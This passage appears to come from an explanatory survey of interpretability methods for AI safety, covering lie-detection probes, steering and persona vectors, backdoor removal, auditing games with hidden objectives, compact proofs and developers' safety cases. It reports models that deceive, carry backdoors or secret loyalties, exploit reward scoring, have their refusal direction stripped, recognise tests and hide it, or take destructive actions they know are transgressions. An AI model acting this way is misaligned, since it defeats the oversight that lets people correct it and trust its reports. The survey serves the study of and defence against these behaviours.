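Lies are harder to define than harmful requests, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. The words alone may not show whether the model is lying. In 2025, Apollo Research trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as the model made honest and dishonest statements on instruction. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in several test scenarios. Apollo still considered this too weak for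 a robust defence.

Tests on a wider range of lies support that caution. On Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models, existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses separate directions for what a model knows and for the persona it has adopted. An actor and a liar may both say something they know to be false, so a detector needs more than a direction for falsehood.

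Probes also need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap instead had an AI agent or a simple search choose single neurons, based on the passages that activate them and the words they make the model more likely to output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples.

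### Steering a behaviour

To steer a model, researchers usually add a fixed vector v to its residual stream while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found such vectors for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they averaged a model's activations under prompts that encouraged it and subtracted the average under prompts that discouraged it. Adding one of these "persona vectors" strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

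The vectors also helped predict the side effects of further training. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on various datasets and measured how far their activations moved along each vector. That movement correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much the models then showed the corresponding trait.

In many open models, the tendency to refuse harmful requests also depends largely on one direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed this direction. Anyone with a model's weights can control it in this way, whatever its developer intended.

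Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off backdoors by steering. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction came from questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

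A direction that works for detection can be useless for control, because a probe may read activations that later layers don't use. Strong steering can also damage the rest of a model's behaviour. Harabor and colleagues found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. They warn that multiple-choice tests can miss this damage because it shows up in written answers.

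A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so researchers can steer a model with that vector without training anything. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as trained steering methods. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

### Auditing a model for a hidden trait

An auditor doesn't know which trait to look for, so a probe for a chosen property may not help. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Of the four teams that looked for the objective, the three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the one that could only send the model prompts did not. Because the successful teams could also search the training data,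 the exercise doesn't show how much access to the weights contributed.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools more systematically. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose their behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set shows how useful those tools are.

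Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers. The most effective ones used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. Models were easier to audit when the researchers had implanted the behaviour by training them on documents describing it rather than on demonstrations of it.

Some AuditBench models may show little of the behaviour that auditors are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before testing its own auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model, after allowing for chance. Only seven passed, and the paper's method worked on all seven. An auditor who finds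 nothing in one of the other six may be right, so a low AuditBench score doesn't always mean that a tool has failed.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a broader problem with these games. Researchers implant the behaviours by training the model on a narrow set of examples, and a trait implanted this way may leave a much more distinct mark than one that developed gradually across the model's whole training. It therefore isn't clear whether a tool that finds implanted traits would also find those that arise naturally.

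Shone and Dunlap used such marks in their audits. They compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The models included some with backdoors and some that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. Developers usually have the earlier version of a model, so they can make this comparison, but it is less useful for finding traits the original already had.

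### From a readable circuit to a proof

Probes and audits rely on samples of a model's behaviour, while a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every such input, but that takes far too long for most tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how understanding a network can shorten the proof.

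"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each network has one attention head and no feed-forward neurons. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to.

Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39, the three 39s together have a weight of 3 and the 40 has a weight of 3.4. The 40 therefore gets about 53 per cent of the attention, just enough to outweigh the 39s if the copying works equally well for both numbers. If the 39s were 38s, the 40 would get about 80 per cent.

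This mechanism lets the researchers skip most sequences. The output scores are essentially a weighted average of what the head copies, so if a wrong answer can't get the top score with 12 or with 25 in the sequence, it can't get it with a mixture of the two. To cover 40, 12, 25, 7, the researchers need to check only the sequences that combine 40 and 7 with 12 alone or with 25 alone. Gross and colleagues proved that this works in general for one-layer transformers without feed-forward neurons.

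They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used different amounts of their explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of these versions.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
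| The same, with cruder estimates of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks were equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must use the worst possible value for anything it doesn't calculate exactly. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same choice. One choice makes them 5 and −5, and the other makes them −5 and 5, so the total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. Taking better account of what such parts share raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

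These losses can build up quickly. The calculation that decides where the head attends multiplies several matrices. A single direction for a number's size describes the product almost completely, and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

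This is one reason the method has been limited to small models, since a large model has many more layers in which errors could build up. Language also has far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. And a proof needs an exact statement of what the model should do. "Pick the largest number" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a comparable definition of giving safe advice.

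Even so, proofs are a useful test of explanations, as they were for the networks that combine card shuffles. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that precise and accurate explanations lead to stronger guarantees and shorter proofs.

### What an unexplained 1 per cent can do

An account that covers 99 per cent of a network may seem nearly as good as a guarantee. But suppose the network's score for some action is

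y = a + b

where a is the part researchers can explain and b is the rest. Let a have a variance of 1. Let b be 0 on all inputs except a random one in a million, where it is 100. The variance of b is then about

100² / 1,000,000 = 0.01

The explanation accounts for 1/1.01, or 99 per cent, of the variation in the score. But on the rare inputs, b is 100 times the typical size of a and determines what the network does.

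The 99 per cent figure limits how often this happens. By Chebyshev's inequality, b can differ from its average by more than c on at most 0.01/c² of inputs, or by more than 1 on at most 1 per cent of them. The bound holds only for inputs like those the researchers measured. If b responds to a trigger, someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

The same problem arises when researchers count parts of the network instead of variation. One per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons is about 4,600, and Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control its choice between "have" and "has", so a harmful circuit could easily fit in the unexplained part. To rule that out, researchers would need a limit on b for every possible input, which is much harder to obtain than a high average.

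### Training models to be readable

Developers could also train models in ways that leave less unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a computation over many parts.

For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well. One circuit determines whether a string in computer code should close with a single or double quotation mark. Early neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies that type to the end of the string. When the researchers disabled only the few parts in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

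*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. The weights that are zero need no explanation, and the paper finds that people can describe the role of a substantial fraction of the rest, which isn't true of ordinary models.

OpenAI's researchers estimated that their readable, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A developer that accepted this inefficiency would fall far behind its competitors.

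The researchers suggest a use for sparse models that needs less compute. They trained one alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that a combination of layers from both could still predict text. The sparse model might then help explain particular behaviours of the ordinary one. The explanation would be only as good as the translation, a limitation it shares with learned dictionaries.

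### Whether to rely on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A model that deceives people might pass tests of its behaviour, so he wants developers to have something like a medical scan that would reveal the deception by examining the model's internals. The essay set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

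A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of research had produced little practical value. They think large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow, and prefer to start from patterns across the whole network, such as a representation of honesty. Weather forecasters similarly track pressure systems instead of molecules.

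This disagreement is mainly about circuits. Probes and steering vectors fit Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach because they don't require tracing a computation neuron by neuron. The success of misuse probes therefore supports monitoring a model's activations, but not the more ambitious plan to reverse-engineer the model. Cammarata thinks the outlook for that plan is far better than researchers had feared. So far, however, the evidence is more about whether neurons can be read than whether whole models are safe.

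In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI, but that other methods also have serious weaknesses, so developers should use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. An extra layer helps only if it catches dangerous models that the others miss. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models will together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they both miss the same models.

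AuditBench supports Nanda's practice of comparing interpretability with simpler methods, since prompting did better than interpretability there. But prompting works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use. Amodei's argument is stronger if models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### Internal evidence in developers' safety claims

Developers already use internal evidence to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for it. The company searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those representations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. This method can't rule out other such representations that the researchers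 missed.

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model often recognised tests or reasoned about how it would be graded, and didn't always say so. The model also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. This finding is more informative than the behaviour alone, because a model that had misunderstood its instructions would need a different remedy.

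For the company's overall argument, internal evidence is one support among many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four grounds for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training these models received
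- an assessment of the models themselves

Analyses of activations belong to the last of these. Anthropic's wider case also relies on monitoring and on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Outside reviewers have questioned how much these assessments would catch. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened it. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use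 for weeks without a major incident.

METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.
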